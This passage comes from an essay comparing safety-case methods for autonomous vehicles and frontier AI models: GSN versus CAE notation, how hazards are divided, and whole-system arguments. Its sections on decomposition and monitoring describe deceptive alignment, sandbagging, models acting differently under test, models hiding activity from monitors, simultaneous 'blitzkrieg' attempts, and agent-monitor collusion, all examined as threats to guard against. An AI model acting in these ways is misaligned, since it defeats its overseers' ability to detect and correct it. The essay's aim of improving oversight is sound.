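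The evidence becomes more direct, but gathering it takes much more testing. With crash counts from whole-vehicle tests, a developer doesn't have to argue how misses lead to crashes or assume that misses are independent. But to show with 99% confidence that the risk per approach is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need about 46,000 approaches to stopped cars without a single crash. ISCaP reached a similar limit with 1,546 frames by assuming that misses were independent. A simulator could provide 46,000 approaches, but the developer would then have to show that it represents real roads, the goal that AMLAS left undeveloped. Current public evidence falls well short of this. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that the evidence still consists mainly of benchmark results.

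### How driverless operators divide the claim

Waymo (2023) sorts hazards into architectural, behavioral and operational ones, the last arising while the fleet is in service. Its top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria for judging whether its driving system is ready for release.

Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, uses a similar division. Its three parts are the driving software, the vehicle platform, and operations, which include remote staff who advise the car. But Zoox adds together its risk estimates for each part to get the expected number of miles per collision, injury or death. It must update this estimate and meet its targets before any safety-relevant change to the software, hardware or operations.

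Zoox's software has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning, but the main estimate largely treats them as one. Zoox uses simulation to search for scenarios in which the car is likely to crash, then weights the results by how often its fleet encounters them. This resembles ISCaP without the misperception term. An end-to-end network could therefore replace Zoox's software without changing the top of the argument. Zoox still tests perception-sensitive situations on a closed course, because simulators reproduce them poorly.

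But an outsider can't check the conclusion. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) points out that Zoox aims to be "significantly safer" than human drivers but publishes neither a definition of "significantly" nor its current figure. Qi Hommes, a Zoox vice president, says in Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) that three million miles of real driving have given the company "quite a high confidence" in its predictions. That is plausible for minor collisions. But even three million miles without a death would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one death per million miles, many times the rate for human drivers.

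The hazard list can also fail in a modular system. About three weeks before Zoox published its framework, it recalled all 105 of its robotaxis because one had driven into an active fire scene in Las Vegas. According to the recall report at NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. A list based on human crashes could easily understate this hazard, since most people would see the smoke and stop.

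Zoox also has a separate collision checker, which uses its own perception and can overrule the main software's planned path. According to the survey of end-to-end driving, practical systems will probably need something similar. Engineers can test a checker separately from the end-to-end network, but their safety case also has to show that the two don't miss the same things, since heavy smoke could plausibly blind both. For now, Wayve has a human in this role. When its taxis began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, each had a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

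## Which published safety arguments for frontier models use GSN, and which do not?

Carmakers now have a published outline for arguing that a trained component is safe. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers of frontier models have no comparable standard. So far, these developers have safety case sketches, which are published draft safety cases with some evidence assumed or missing.

Only some of these sketches use GSN. Feakins and colleagues use it, as does *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework on which much of the later work builds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans and colleagues) uses CAE. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) also uses CAE, and gives its example in prose as well. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published three sketches in 2024.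 The first is a numbered list of claims with no diagram notation.

Three more sketches followed in 2025, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues; Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues; and Korbak, Clymer and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues cite all three as work that aims to use safety-case notation, but do not specify GSN or CAE.

| Sketch | Date | Claim argued | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues | 2024 | A group of AI systems is unlikely to cause a catastrophe where the developer deploys it | GSN, with much of the reasoning in prose |
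| Anthropic | 2024 | The developer would prevent or catch sabotage by a highly capable model | Numbered claims in prose (first sketch) |
| Balesni and colleagues | 2024 | An AI agent that produces training data poses no unacceptable risk during a year of use | Numbered prose and CAE |
| Goemans and colleagues | 2024 | A model lacks the ability to create unacceptable cyber risk | CAE |
| Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | 2025 | A model is aligned, with debate between AI systems as part of the support | Safety-case notation, type not specified |
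| Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues | 2025 | Safeguards protect adequately against misuse | Safety-case notation, type not specified |
| Korbak, Clymer and colleagues | 2025 | Control measures would stop a model from causing harm even if it tried | Safety-case notation, type not specified |
| Feakins and colleagues | 2026 | A frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact | GSN |

These are drafts about hypothetical systems, and no company relied on them to release a model. Feakins and colleagues add that none of the frontier safety case work they cite had gone through formal peer review.

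### Reasons for choosing a notation

The reasons authors give for choosing a notation are brief and have little to do with trained models. Clymer and colleagues say they use GSN "following UK standards". They cite the SCSC standard, which explains how to draw a GSN argument but doesn't show that GSN suits an AI model better than CAE.

Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler and many of their readers would be new to both notations. By their count, GSN has six building blocks and two kinds of connector, while CAE has three components. The advantage is smaller in practice, because their template also needs side-claims, defeaters and claims marked as out of scope, which bring it to six kinds of element.

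Balesni and colleagues say that their CAE sketch follows the notation in Goemans and colleagues' work. Joshua Clymer, who was lead author on the GSN framework, also co-wrote the sketch, which appeared eight months after the framework. At least some authors don't seem strongly committed to either notation.

Feakins and colleagues give a more substantial reason for using GSN, which is that high-risk industries already use it widely, including in work at NASA. They think that frontier developers who borrow the idea of a safety case should also borrow the methods that go with it. Familiarity with GSN is an advantage if the assessors come from those industries, but it is weaker evidence that GSN leads to better arguments. Feakins and colleagues also warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. A GSN diagram can be part of such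 an exercise as easily as any other document.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) works on safety cases with several developers and research groups. It wrote in 2024 that GSN and CAE both offer a standard way to present arguments that are incomplete, or that are structured at the top and unstructured further down, but that it was "not sure how much structure is appropriate" for AI. It also expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the structure. That is probably right, but an argument's structure still affects whether people debate the claim that most needs scrutiny.

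### One inference in three forms

Take the developer from the first section, whose model completed none of fifty hacking tasks. The developer wants to conclude that the model could not carry out a serious cyberattack. In prose, the argument might be:

> The model completed none of fifty hacking tasks. These tasks are easier than a serious cyberattack, so the model could not carry out such an attack, even with a determined user.

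In GSN, it might look like this:

- Goal G1: The model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, even if its user tried to make it do so.
  - Context C1: a definition of "serious cyberattack".
- Strategy S1, beneath G1: argue from the model's failure on easier hacking tasks.
- Goal G2, beneath S1: The model completed none of the fifty tasks. Solution: the test report.

And in CAE:

- Claim C1: The model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, even if its user tried to make it do so.
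- Argument A1, beneath C1: substitute the fifty tasks for a real attack.
  - Side-claim W1: A model able to carry out a serious cyberattack would have completed at least one of the fifty tasks in this test.
- Claim C2, beneath A1: The model completed none of the fifty tasks. Evidence: the test report.

W1 is the warrant, the statement that justifies drawing the conclusion from the test result. If W1 and C2 are both true, C1 follows. C2 is easy to check, so nearly all the doubt about the argument is about W1, which combines the three conditions from the first section: realistic tasks, thorough elicitation and no sandbagging.

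Tasks that are easier for a human expert may not be easier for a model, and a model could fail fifty small puzzles and still be good at tricking an employee into revealing a password. The prose version still sounds reasonable because the word "easier" seems to imply W1. Readers can't object that W1 is missing until they notice that the argument needs it.

The GSN version looks more rigorous but has the same gap. By drawing G2 as the only goal beneath G1, the author implicitly accepts W1, which appears nowhere in the diagram. The author could write W1 in a justification oval, but then no evidence could go beneath it. A better solution is to add W1 as a second goal beside G2, with its own evidence. GSN allows but does not require this, and SCSC's warning against hiding claims in strategies supports it. W1 would still look like any other subgoal, although it is about the quality of the test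 and G2 is about the result.

CAE's main advantage here is that it has a regular place for the warrant, called the side-claim. An author who draws A1 has to either write a side-claim or deliberately leave it out. Goemans and colleagues use side-claims well. One says that the tasks and pass marks are adequate, meaning that if the model fails the tasks, the risk in question is of no concern. Another covers whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. But an author could also write only "the tasks are representative", without saying what the tasks have to represent.

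GSN is better at showing what the words in a claim mean. Context C1 is attached to the goal, so a reviewer sees that "serious" has a definition and where to find it. Goemans and colleagues put their definitions in an appendix, including that of "uplift", which they define as help that raises an attacker to the level of a more skilled kind of attacker. A reader who sees only the diagram could easily think "cannot uplift" also rules out helping someone carry out more attacks at the same level of skill, but Goemans and colleagues leave that possibility to future work.

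### What the published prose leaves out, and what it keeps

In the prose sketches, a missing warrant is easy to overlook. Clymer and colleagues summarize the standard inability argument in six statements, one of which is that a red team has designed tasks "intended to be such that" a model that fails them could not cause the harm. This describes only what the red team intended, so it could be true even if the tasks were useless. The argument requires the stronger claim that the red team succeeded in designing such tasks.

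In Anthropic's first sketch, the hypothetical developer monitors the model's internal activity for signs of sabotage. Each main claim and each supporting test is numbered, so a reader can follow the references between them. The argument also assumes that the model could not learn to hide this activity from monitoring that was not used in its training. Anthropic states this assumption in a paragraph about precautions but does not number it, so a reviewer who checked only the numbered claims would miss it.

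Balesni and colleagues are more explicit at the top of their numbered outline. They divide the risk from the agent into separate threats, argue that each is acceptable, and then state the warrant on its own line: if no identified risk is unacceptable, the overall risk is acceptable. A reader can then object that several acceptable risks may add up to an unacceptable one, or that the developer may not have identified them all. Goemans and colleagues use a side-claim to state that neither problem applies. Prose can therefore be as explicit as CAE, but only if the author remembers to state the warrant.

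Lower down, the same outline gives different kinds of statement the same indentation. One item is a test result, and the next is the claim that the test resembles real use. The second is a warrant for relying on the first, but the reader can tell this only from the wording.

Prose can convey things that the diagrams usually leave out, such as how confident the author is in a claim, if only with a word like "probably". Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their claims are binary, as though a supported claim were certain, and suggest that probabilities might be more accurate. Clymer and colleagues make probabilities on GSN nodes optional. Without them, a claim that is 99% likely appears in the same rectangle as one that is 60% likely.

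Balesni and colleagues' finished outline also leaves out the history of the argument. Their hypothetical developer tries two inability arguments and abandons both before settling on the final case. In one, the agent succeeds about half the time when testers tell it to carry out a simulated attack. An assessor would surely want to know that the developer first tried to show that the agent couldn't carry out the attack and found that it could.

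### The complaint about missing arguments

Feakins and colleagues complain that claim C2.2 of the cyber template has evidence but no argument. As they quote it, the claim is that there is no risk of novel cyberattack, meaning an attack that uses methods nobody yet knows about. Goemans and colleagues support it with evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and can take the system offline quickly in an emergency.

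The explanation of the template contains no argument linking this evidence to C2.2, so Feakins and colleagues are right that one is missing. They are also right that this matters, because it is hard to think of an argument that would work. Monitoring and a quick shutdown can limit the harm from a new kind of attack, but a developer needs them only if such attacks might happen, so the evidence can't show that there is no risk.

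Goemans and colleagues explain a more modest aim, which is to keep the risk from novel attacks acceptable. An argument node for that claim might read, "If a new kind of attack appears, the developer will notice it and respond before the harm becomes unacceptable." This inference is at least plausible, and it is specific enough to criticize. The harm might come too fast, or the developer might be unwilling to withdraw a profitable product. Goemans and colleagues list both of these good objections as defeaters, but their template never states the inference they challenge.

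The complaint applies to more than C2.2. Throughout the template, evidence attaches directly to the lowest claims, with no argument node in between. Goemans and colleagues first describe arguments as showing "how the evidence substantiates the claims", but then use them only to break claims into subclaims. Omitting the argument between evidence and claim does no harm when the claim is only that the model got a certain score, since the test results almost establish that by themselves. The omission matters more for the claim that testers brought out the model's full ability, because the evidence there includes an audit of the developer's management, and it is not obvious how much one can infer about the quality of a test from such an audit.

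Switching to GSN would not solve this problem, because solutions attach directly to the goals they support. In their own case study, Feakins and colleagues divide the control of each hazard into development, deployment and the period after deployment, and attach evidence directly to the goals beneath. Much of this evidence comes from published research on safety techniques, including a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data. Such a study shows how filtering affected the models in its experiments. A developer would still have to argue that filtering works as well on a different model with different data, and a solution symbol has no space for that argument.

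In GSN, an author can use an assurance claim point, as AMLAS does, to mark where the reader needs further grounds for confidence. Feakins and colleagues include this mark in the key to their diagrams. In CAE, an author can add an argument node for the same purpose. In either notation, the author has to decide to write down why the evidence is good enough, which is sometimes necessary even when it feels unnecessary.

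### Has anyone tested which notation works better?

When authors explain their choice of notation, none cites a study in which people reviewed the same AI safety argument in different notations. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an article for AISI by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, lists which notation works best for frontier AI among the things that "we currently don't know".

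Researchers could test this by writing one inability argument in GSN, CAE and prose, and planting the same mistakes in each version, such as a missing warrant or a test result that doesn't support its claim. Each reviewer would then read one version, and the researchers would count the mistakes they find. Balesni and colleagues' example already exists in two of the three forms. The reviewers should include machine learning researchers and professional safety assessors, because Goemans and colleagues chose CAE for people who are new to these notations, while Feakins and colleagues' case for GSN rests largely on its long use by people who already know it.

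## Can the risks of a general-purpose model be divided into subgoals?

A good notation doesn't fix an argument that divides its top claim badly. An analyst can list the causes of overdose for an infusion pump because the pump does one job. The risks of a general-purpose model are harder to list because it writes code, answers medical questions and carries out tasks on the internet, often for people its developer knows nothing about. Two published GSN arguments nevertheless divide the claim that such a model will not cause a catastrophe, but they divide it in quite different ways.

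### Dividing by outcome, then by subsystem

Clymer and colleagues base their framework on methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which engineers go through a system asking how each part could fail and what would follow. It has six steps:

1. Define what the developer wants to deploy, and where. This includes the people and ordinary software around the models.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes. The claim that the AI won't cause a catastrophe becomes several narrower claims, for example that the models' parameters will stay on the company's servers.
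3. Justify the assumptions that don't depend on how the models behave, for example that outsiders can't steal the parameters without an AI's help.
4. Divide the deployed system into subsystems, such as one copy of the model together with the monitors that check its output.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause one together.

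For the last two steps, Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument, which they illustrate with a robber who might steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is a baby who can't walk yet. In a control argument, the robber is in jail, which for a model means isolation or monitoring. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber could take the diamond but is firmly committed to obeying the law, so this type of argument has to support a disposition claim. In a deference argument, the owner hires a security service and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe. For AI, this means relying on a credible AI adviser's judgment that another system is safe.

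Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these types in order as models improve. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work could probably also do some of the dangerous tasks, so developers could no longer use an inability argument.

### Dividing by hazardous event, then by stage

Feakins and colleagues start from hazardous events, which are events that can cause harm. In outline, their case study looks like this:

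- Goal: The frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
  - Hazardous event: deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to pursue other aims.
    - Controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.
  - Hazardous event: capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
    - Controls during development, at deployment and after deployment.

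The lower division is easy to complete, since every control has to act before, during or after release. It also covers training decisions that an argument starting at release can leave out. The upper division is harder to defend. CBRN capability is about what a model can do, while deceptive alignment is about why it behaves as it does, and a deceptive model could cause many kinds of harm. So unlike a keypad error and a pump fault, the two events are not separate portions of the risk.

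### Who lists the hazards?

Feakins and colleagues say their two events are only examples from many, so the case study can't establish its top goal and isn't meant to. In a real safety case, the author could add an undeveloped goal for the remaining hazards, which would at least show that the argument doesn't yet address them.

Dividing a model's risks into subgoals requires someone to decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as those that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But Feakins and colleagues point out that goal misspecification, in which developers give a system the wrong objective, is a well-known hazard that may do little harm in one setting and great harm in another. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it could cost billions, and who would decide. This threshold is hard to apply because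 a developer who finds a badly specified goal often doesn't yet know what the consequences will be.

Restricting the system's use can also shorten the list. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a chat console open to 1,000 beta users. This limits how many people use the model and what it can affect directly, but hardly limits what users ask it for.

Clymer and colleagues accept that a red team, the people who search for ways to cause harm with the model, will inevitably miss some. They instead ask the developer to show that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users and with the AI itself. This is more realistic than claiming to have found every route to disaster, because a route that nobody can find is less urgent than one an attacker could discover in a week. A margin of safety also helps. If a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous tasks, it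 will probably also fail at unlisted harmful strategies that are about as hard as those tasks. The list matters more as the margin shrinks, which is also when the red team finds it hardest to keep up. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could show a red team to be competitive with a model whose plans are better than any human's.

A list of hazards that begins with public release would omit harm during testing, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers while its developer was evaluating it. This hazard would fit in Feakins and colleagues' development stage, and also in Clymer and colleagues' framework, which counts some internal use and testing as deployment. With either approach, someone still has to identify the hazard and record it.

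Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a counter-case, which they call a "risk case", for evaluators to read alongside the developer's argument. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. Neither objection shows that independent experts would fail to find hazards missing from the developer's argument.

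### Hazards that combine

Clymer and colleagues mention in a footnote that an AI system might choose to work with terrorists on a weapon of mass destruction. This would be both misuse and misalignment, so it is hard to place in Feakins and colleagues' division. The evidence under the CBRN branch might be that the model refuses requests for help with weapons. But a deceptively aligned model might refuse during testing and then help a user whose plans suited its own aims. The refusals are therefore good evidence about CBRN risk only if the goal in the misalignment branch is true.

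GSN can show this dependence if the author draws the goal about deceptive alignment under both branches. A reviewer would then see that doubt about that goal affects the whole case.

A control for one hazard can also make another worse. Feakins and colleagues note, for example, that a developer who uses training on human ratings to reduce CBRN risk might choose to accept more sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their case study has no branch for sycophancy. This gap could matter even though sycophancy seems minor beside a biological weapon, because a sycophantic model might also tell its developers what they want to hear about its safety.

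Clymer and colleagues have a separate step for interactions, at least between subsystems. They reject the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for total risk, which assumes that each of *n* subsystems has the same independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. One reason is that a developer who catches one attempt can react before the next. With 300 subsystems and *p* at 1%, the formula gives a total risk of 95%.

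Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, that the developer catches it 19% of the time, and that it otherwise fails unnoticed. If the developer shuts everything down after the first attempt it catches, the chance that an attempt succeeds before then is at most

P(succeeds) ÷ [P(caught) + P(succeeds)] = 1 ÷ (19 + 1) = 5%.

This holds no matter how many attempts the models would make, but only if they make them one at a time. If all 300 subsystems act at once, a strategy Clymer and colleagues call a "blitzkrieg", the developer has no chance to react and the risk returns to 95%. Even separate attempts may not be independent, since a model that fails unnoticed could learn something about the monitoring. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving models some practice attempts before measuring how often they succeed.

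Two other collective strategies are harder to test. AI systems that help run hospitals or power grids could threaten to stop working, and many systems could pool their abilities to do what none could do alone. To test pooled abilities, Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how the quality of bioweapon research changes as the number of cooperating systems grows from 10 to 1,000. The systems might underperform together in this test, though a developer could check a random sample of individual outputs for obvious underperformance.

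### Ten subgoals, each with 5% doubt

Suppose a developer divides "this model will not cause a catastrophe" into ten subgoals, each ruling out one kind of catastrophe, and a reviewer thinks each subgoal has a 5% chance of being false. The top goal is false if any subgoal is false, so by the union bound its chance of being false is at most the sum of the subgoals' chances, 10 × 5% = 50%. If the subgoals are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they share a single cause that would make all ten false together, and are otherwise true, it is 5%.

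| Where each subgoal's 5% doubt comes from | Chance that at least one is false | Chance that all ten are false |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes that never occur together | 50% | 0% |
| Independent causes | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion |
| Mostly one shared assumption, with a 4% chance of being false | 14% | About 4% |
| Only one shared assumption, with a 5% chance of being false | 5% | 5% |

Every row except the last gives a poor result for a safety case, and even 5% is too high. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable risk of catastrophe. The union bound guarantees a risk that low only if the reviewer's doubts about the ten subgoals average no more than 0.01%, which is 500 times smaller than 5%.

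A shared assumption makes the top goal more likely to be true here, because the doubts overlap instead of adding up. But if the assumption is false, it defeats every subgoal at once. It also limits what further evidence can achieve. In the third row, 4% doubt would remain even if the developer removed all doubt specific to the ten branches.

In both published divisions, the branches share assumptions. Clymer and colleagues' control and trustworthiness arguments all require that nobody has stolen the model's parameters, because a thief could run the model without the monitoring. Feakins and colleagues cite deliberative alignment, which trains a model on written safety rules, as a control against scheming, and they also rely on it to reduce the remaining CBRN risk. If its effects didn't carry over to some new situation, both branches could lose a control at once. If a model detected that it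 was being tested and changed its behavior, test results under every branch could be misleading.

Shared causes are worse when the argument relies on backups. Clymer and colleagues describe a setup in which a catastrophe happens only if three models, an agent and its monitors, all misbehave. If each misbehaves 5% of the time independently, all three misbehave together about once in 8,000 times. If the cause is fully shared, they misbehave together 5% of the time, so the monitors don't reduce the risk.

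Clymer and colleagues respond by listing the possible causes of joint failure. Monitors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, one malicious prompt may fool both the agent and the monitors, and all the models may defect when the same opportunity arises. The developer then argues that each cause is unlikely, for instance by training the monitors on different data. This is sensible, but the list of causes can be incomplete. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as only moderately strong. They call the arrangement of an agent and its monitors "particularly dubious" because the models share so many inputs.

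One proposal is to combine any probabilities on the GSN diagram using the rule P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. The rule is correct even when A and B share a cause. With ten subgoals, though, someone has to estimate how likely the tenth is to be true given that the other nine are, and it is hard to see what data would support that estimate.

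### An adversary inside one opaque part

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2025 control sketch, questions whether safety engineering is the right approach at all. In *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of short posts, he argues that developers want safety cases for AI mainly to deal with risks from an adversary, which may be the model, its user or both. He adds that an AI system is a fairly simple arrangement of poorly understood components, while safety engineers mostly deal with complicated systems.

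Feakins and colleagues, who want developers to use more of safety engineering, offer some support for his first reason. They note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and cite research on how difficult it is in practice to move from one to the other.

An adversary makes gaps in the list more dangerous. A battery failure in a pump is no more likely because the analyst forgot it, but an attacker who finds nine of ten routes blocked will try the tenth. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence of the risk from someone who is trying to cause the failure. Clymer and colleagues allow for this in their control arguments by assuming that every untrusted model and user follows the best strategy available. The strength of the evidence is then limited by how well the red team searches for that strategy.

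The second reason is a more direct problem for decomposition, because a model's knowledge of biology and its willingness to deceive are in the same parameters. Training that changes one may change the other, whereas engineers can test a pump's keypad and alarm separately. Clymer and colleagues' fourth step doesn't solve this, since it divides the deployment into copies of a model and their monitors without dividing the model itself. Copies with the same parameters are also likely to share faults. The monitors and access rules around the model are easier to separate, which is one reason to argue about the whole system.

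Adam Scholl replied to Shlegeris that developers may not know how to stop models from becoming adversaries, but that this is a lack of skill, not a permanent feature of AI. He said alignment research has traditionally aimed to gain that skill. Shlegeris agreed that he had taken adversarial models for granted, and that in theory a safety case might not need to consider them. The concession is fair, but users could still misuse a perfectly honest model.

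Another participant thought developers could probably make a safety case with a remaining risk of 1% to 5% for very powerful models that are basically black boxes, and called that risk horrifying. It is 10 to 50 times Clymer and colleagues' example of an acceptable risk.

### Does the method make everything look unsafe?

Oliver Habryka, who commented on Clymer and colleagues' paper, raised a different objection. He argued that an airtight case would be just as hard to make if someone applied the same method to computer security, financial fraud or any other very complex field. The difficulty would then come from the method and reveal little about AI.

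For example, suppose the reviewer's colleague splits each of the ten subgoals in two, and the reviewer again gives every box a 5% doubt because that feels cautious. If the subgoals are independent, the doubt in the top goal rises from 40% to 64%, though nothing about the model has changed. The reviewer should have halved the doubt in each box to 2.5%, which would have kept the total at about 40%. People who judge one box at a time could easily make this mistake, and they have many chances to make it in a large diagram.

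Clymer agreed that people don't usually apply safety cases to security, and thought the main reason was that security involves an intelligent adversary. He defended the method by saying that writing out claims and assumptions clarifies thinking. He said his intuitions had repeatedly been wrong, and that he had often discovered this only by asking what he was assuming. He thought relying on less formal discussion would be significantly worse.

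Habryka's objection shows that a failed safety case is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Banks, for example, operate without proof that nobody will defraud them. But a bank can measure its losses from fraud, absorb them and improve its controls, while a developer can't wait for catastrophes to learn how to prevent them. A developer therefore needs some argument for safety before deployment, though that argument can leave a small enough doubt. Nobody has yet shown how to reduce the doubt that far for a powerful general-purpose model by combining subgoals.

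### A taxonomy as a repair

In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) try to adapt decomposition to AI systems, using CAE. In their view, the classical method assumes that engineers know a system's boundaries and failure modes before they write the argument. But AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, often have no agreed standard of correct behavior to test against, and may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

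Their taxonomy sorts the pieces of a safety case into types:

| Piece | Types |
|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based, constraint-based, capability-based |
| Argument | Demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based, normative |
| Evidence | Empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal methods, operational or field data, model-based |

Authors assemble these pieces with templates, which lay out a whole case, and patterns, which are reusable arguments for recurring problems. One pattern deals with updates to a model after release. Another compares the model's risk with that of an existing system when there is no agreed right answer.

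Shared names would help reviewers compare cases because, as Lee and colleagues point out, two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim". The comparative arguments also reduce the need for a complete hazard list. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, and a reviewer could ask whether it makes more serious errors than the officials who previously did the work. The count would include some errors whose causes nobody had predicted. The comparison is less useful for catastrophic risks, because the developer can't let catastrophes happen in order to count them. Evaluating tenders is also a single job, so its hazards are easier to list than those of the general-purpose model that might do it.

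The taxonomy sorts ways of arguing, not hazards, so an author could use every type of argument in it and still leave out the event that matters. Lee and colleagues say their categories overlap and aren't meant to be exclusive. This is reasonable for describing arguments, but it means the categories can't be used to divide the whole risk into separate parts. They also don't show whether two claims depend on the same assumption.

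Lee and colleagues' proposal for a registry may do more for completeness. Developers would update their safety cases as testing and monitoring produced new results, and oversight bodies could compare the verified cases across systems. If one developer discovered a new hazard, reviewers could check whether the others had considered it. A registry could help build a list of hazards common to AI models, like the one researchers set out to make for infusion pumps, although the list would keep growing as models gained new capabilities.

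## Does it help to argue about the whole system instead of the model?

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use the example of a humanoid robot to explain why safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its makers should limit how hard it can push. In a factory, the people most at risk from the same robot are probably maintenance staff, and the best safeguard may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

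The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific airplane, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that hazards are in a system's environment. If so, nobody can finish a list of hazards for a general-purpose model, but a company might be able to finish one for its own use of that model.

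### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call safety work "upstream" when it is done on a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen a particular use for it, and "downstream" when it concerns an application in its setting.

| | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|
| Typical question | Could the model help someone make a bioweapon? | Could this ship's voyage planner cause a collision? |
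| Where the analysis starts | The model's capabilities | Hazards, their causes and their effects |
| Main controls | Evaluation, further training, filters | Backups, independent protection, carefully built critical parts |

Upstream results are hard to interpret without knowing where the model will be used. Jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, succeed in tests at rates in the tens of percent, while a downstream engineer might allow one dangerous failure in a million hours. McDermid and colleagues say the gap looks enormous, but its importance depends on the use.

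Ideally, the upstream developer would tell the downstream engineer how the model fails, just as the maker of a valve can say that it sometimes sticks. For general-purpose models, McDermid and colleagues suggest "deviation classes", which are general ways of going wrong. One is distributional shift, in which the model receives inputs unlike its training data. The engineer would then work out what this means in the application. If a car's model was trained in France, for example, the engineer would check whether German road signs are the same size, so that the model can still detect them from far enough away.

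McDermid and colleagues call this idea speculative. A deviation is a departure from intended behavior, which is much easier to specify for a valve than for a general-purpose model.

### The BIG argument

The same three researchers also co-wrote an argument that connects the two kinds of safety in GSN. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, call it "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded". It has four modules, or packages of argument that other arguments can refer to:

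- **Ethics.** The benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy are fairly distributed among the people affected.
- **System safety.** The system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both within its defined operating conditions and outside them. This module divides the claim by hazard.
- **Purpose-specific model.** The model meets the safety requirements that the system gives it. This module uses AMLAS.
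- **General-purpose model.** The model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. This module adapts Clymer and colleagues' framework.

The ethics module depends on one or more system modules. Each system module depends on a module for a purpose-specific or general-purpose model. An optional link joins the two kinds of model module when developers have adapted a general-purpose model to a specific purpose.

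Feakins and colleagues asked who decides which harms count. Authors can answer this in the ethics module, and one of its goals is that no group bears risk without benefit. But the module is a template, so someone still has to negotiate the answer with the people affected.

The worked examples show how considering the setting can reveal hazards. In intensive care, the official procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they start an infusion. In an emergency, they may start on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment, a hazard that no accuracy test of the model would reveal.

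The setting in which a model is used can also provide numerical requirements. For a satellite that detects wildfires, these include identifying 95% of the active fires it images and locating each within 200 m. False alarms must not exceed the existing service's average of 52 a month.

The most complete example is a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. One hazard is a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The original model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made such changes in 3%. The developers gave the model the relative change in dose as an input and added a penalty to its training formula:

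λ₂ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

Here λ₂ sets how heavily the penalty counts. After retraining, the rate fell to 8%, which is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. A reviewer can trace the argument from a harm to the patient down to one term in the formula. But the developers measured the same quantity they had penalized, so the result is little evidence about other dangerous patterns of dosing.

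The frontier model example is much less developed. It uses a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American AI safety institutes, which covered the model's biological, cyber and software capabilities and its safeguards. The American institute used jailbreaks to get the model to help with potentially harmful requests. Habli and colleagues respond that a model's safeguards are only one of several controls, and that the wider argument must show whether the controls are enough.

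That is true, but the example names no application, so it doesn't show how a jailbreak rate would affect any higher-level goal. Habli and colleagues also accept that some behavior, such as hiding abilities during tests, is worrying in any setting. They want developers to ensure "with high confidence" that models don't do this, and to assess the safety risk once someone has chosen a use. Their whole-system argument therefore still needs a claim about the model itself.

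### Trusting the simpler parts

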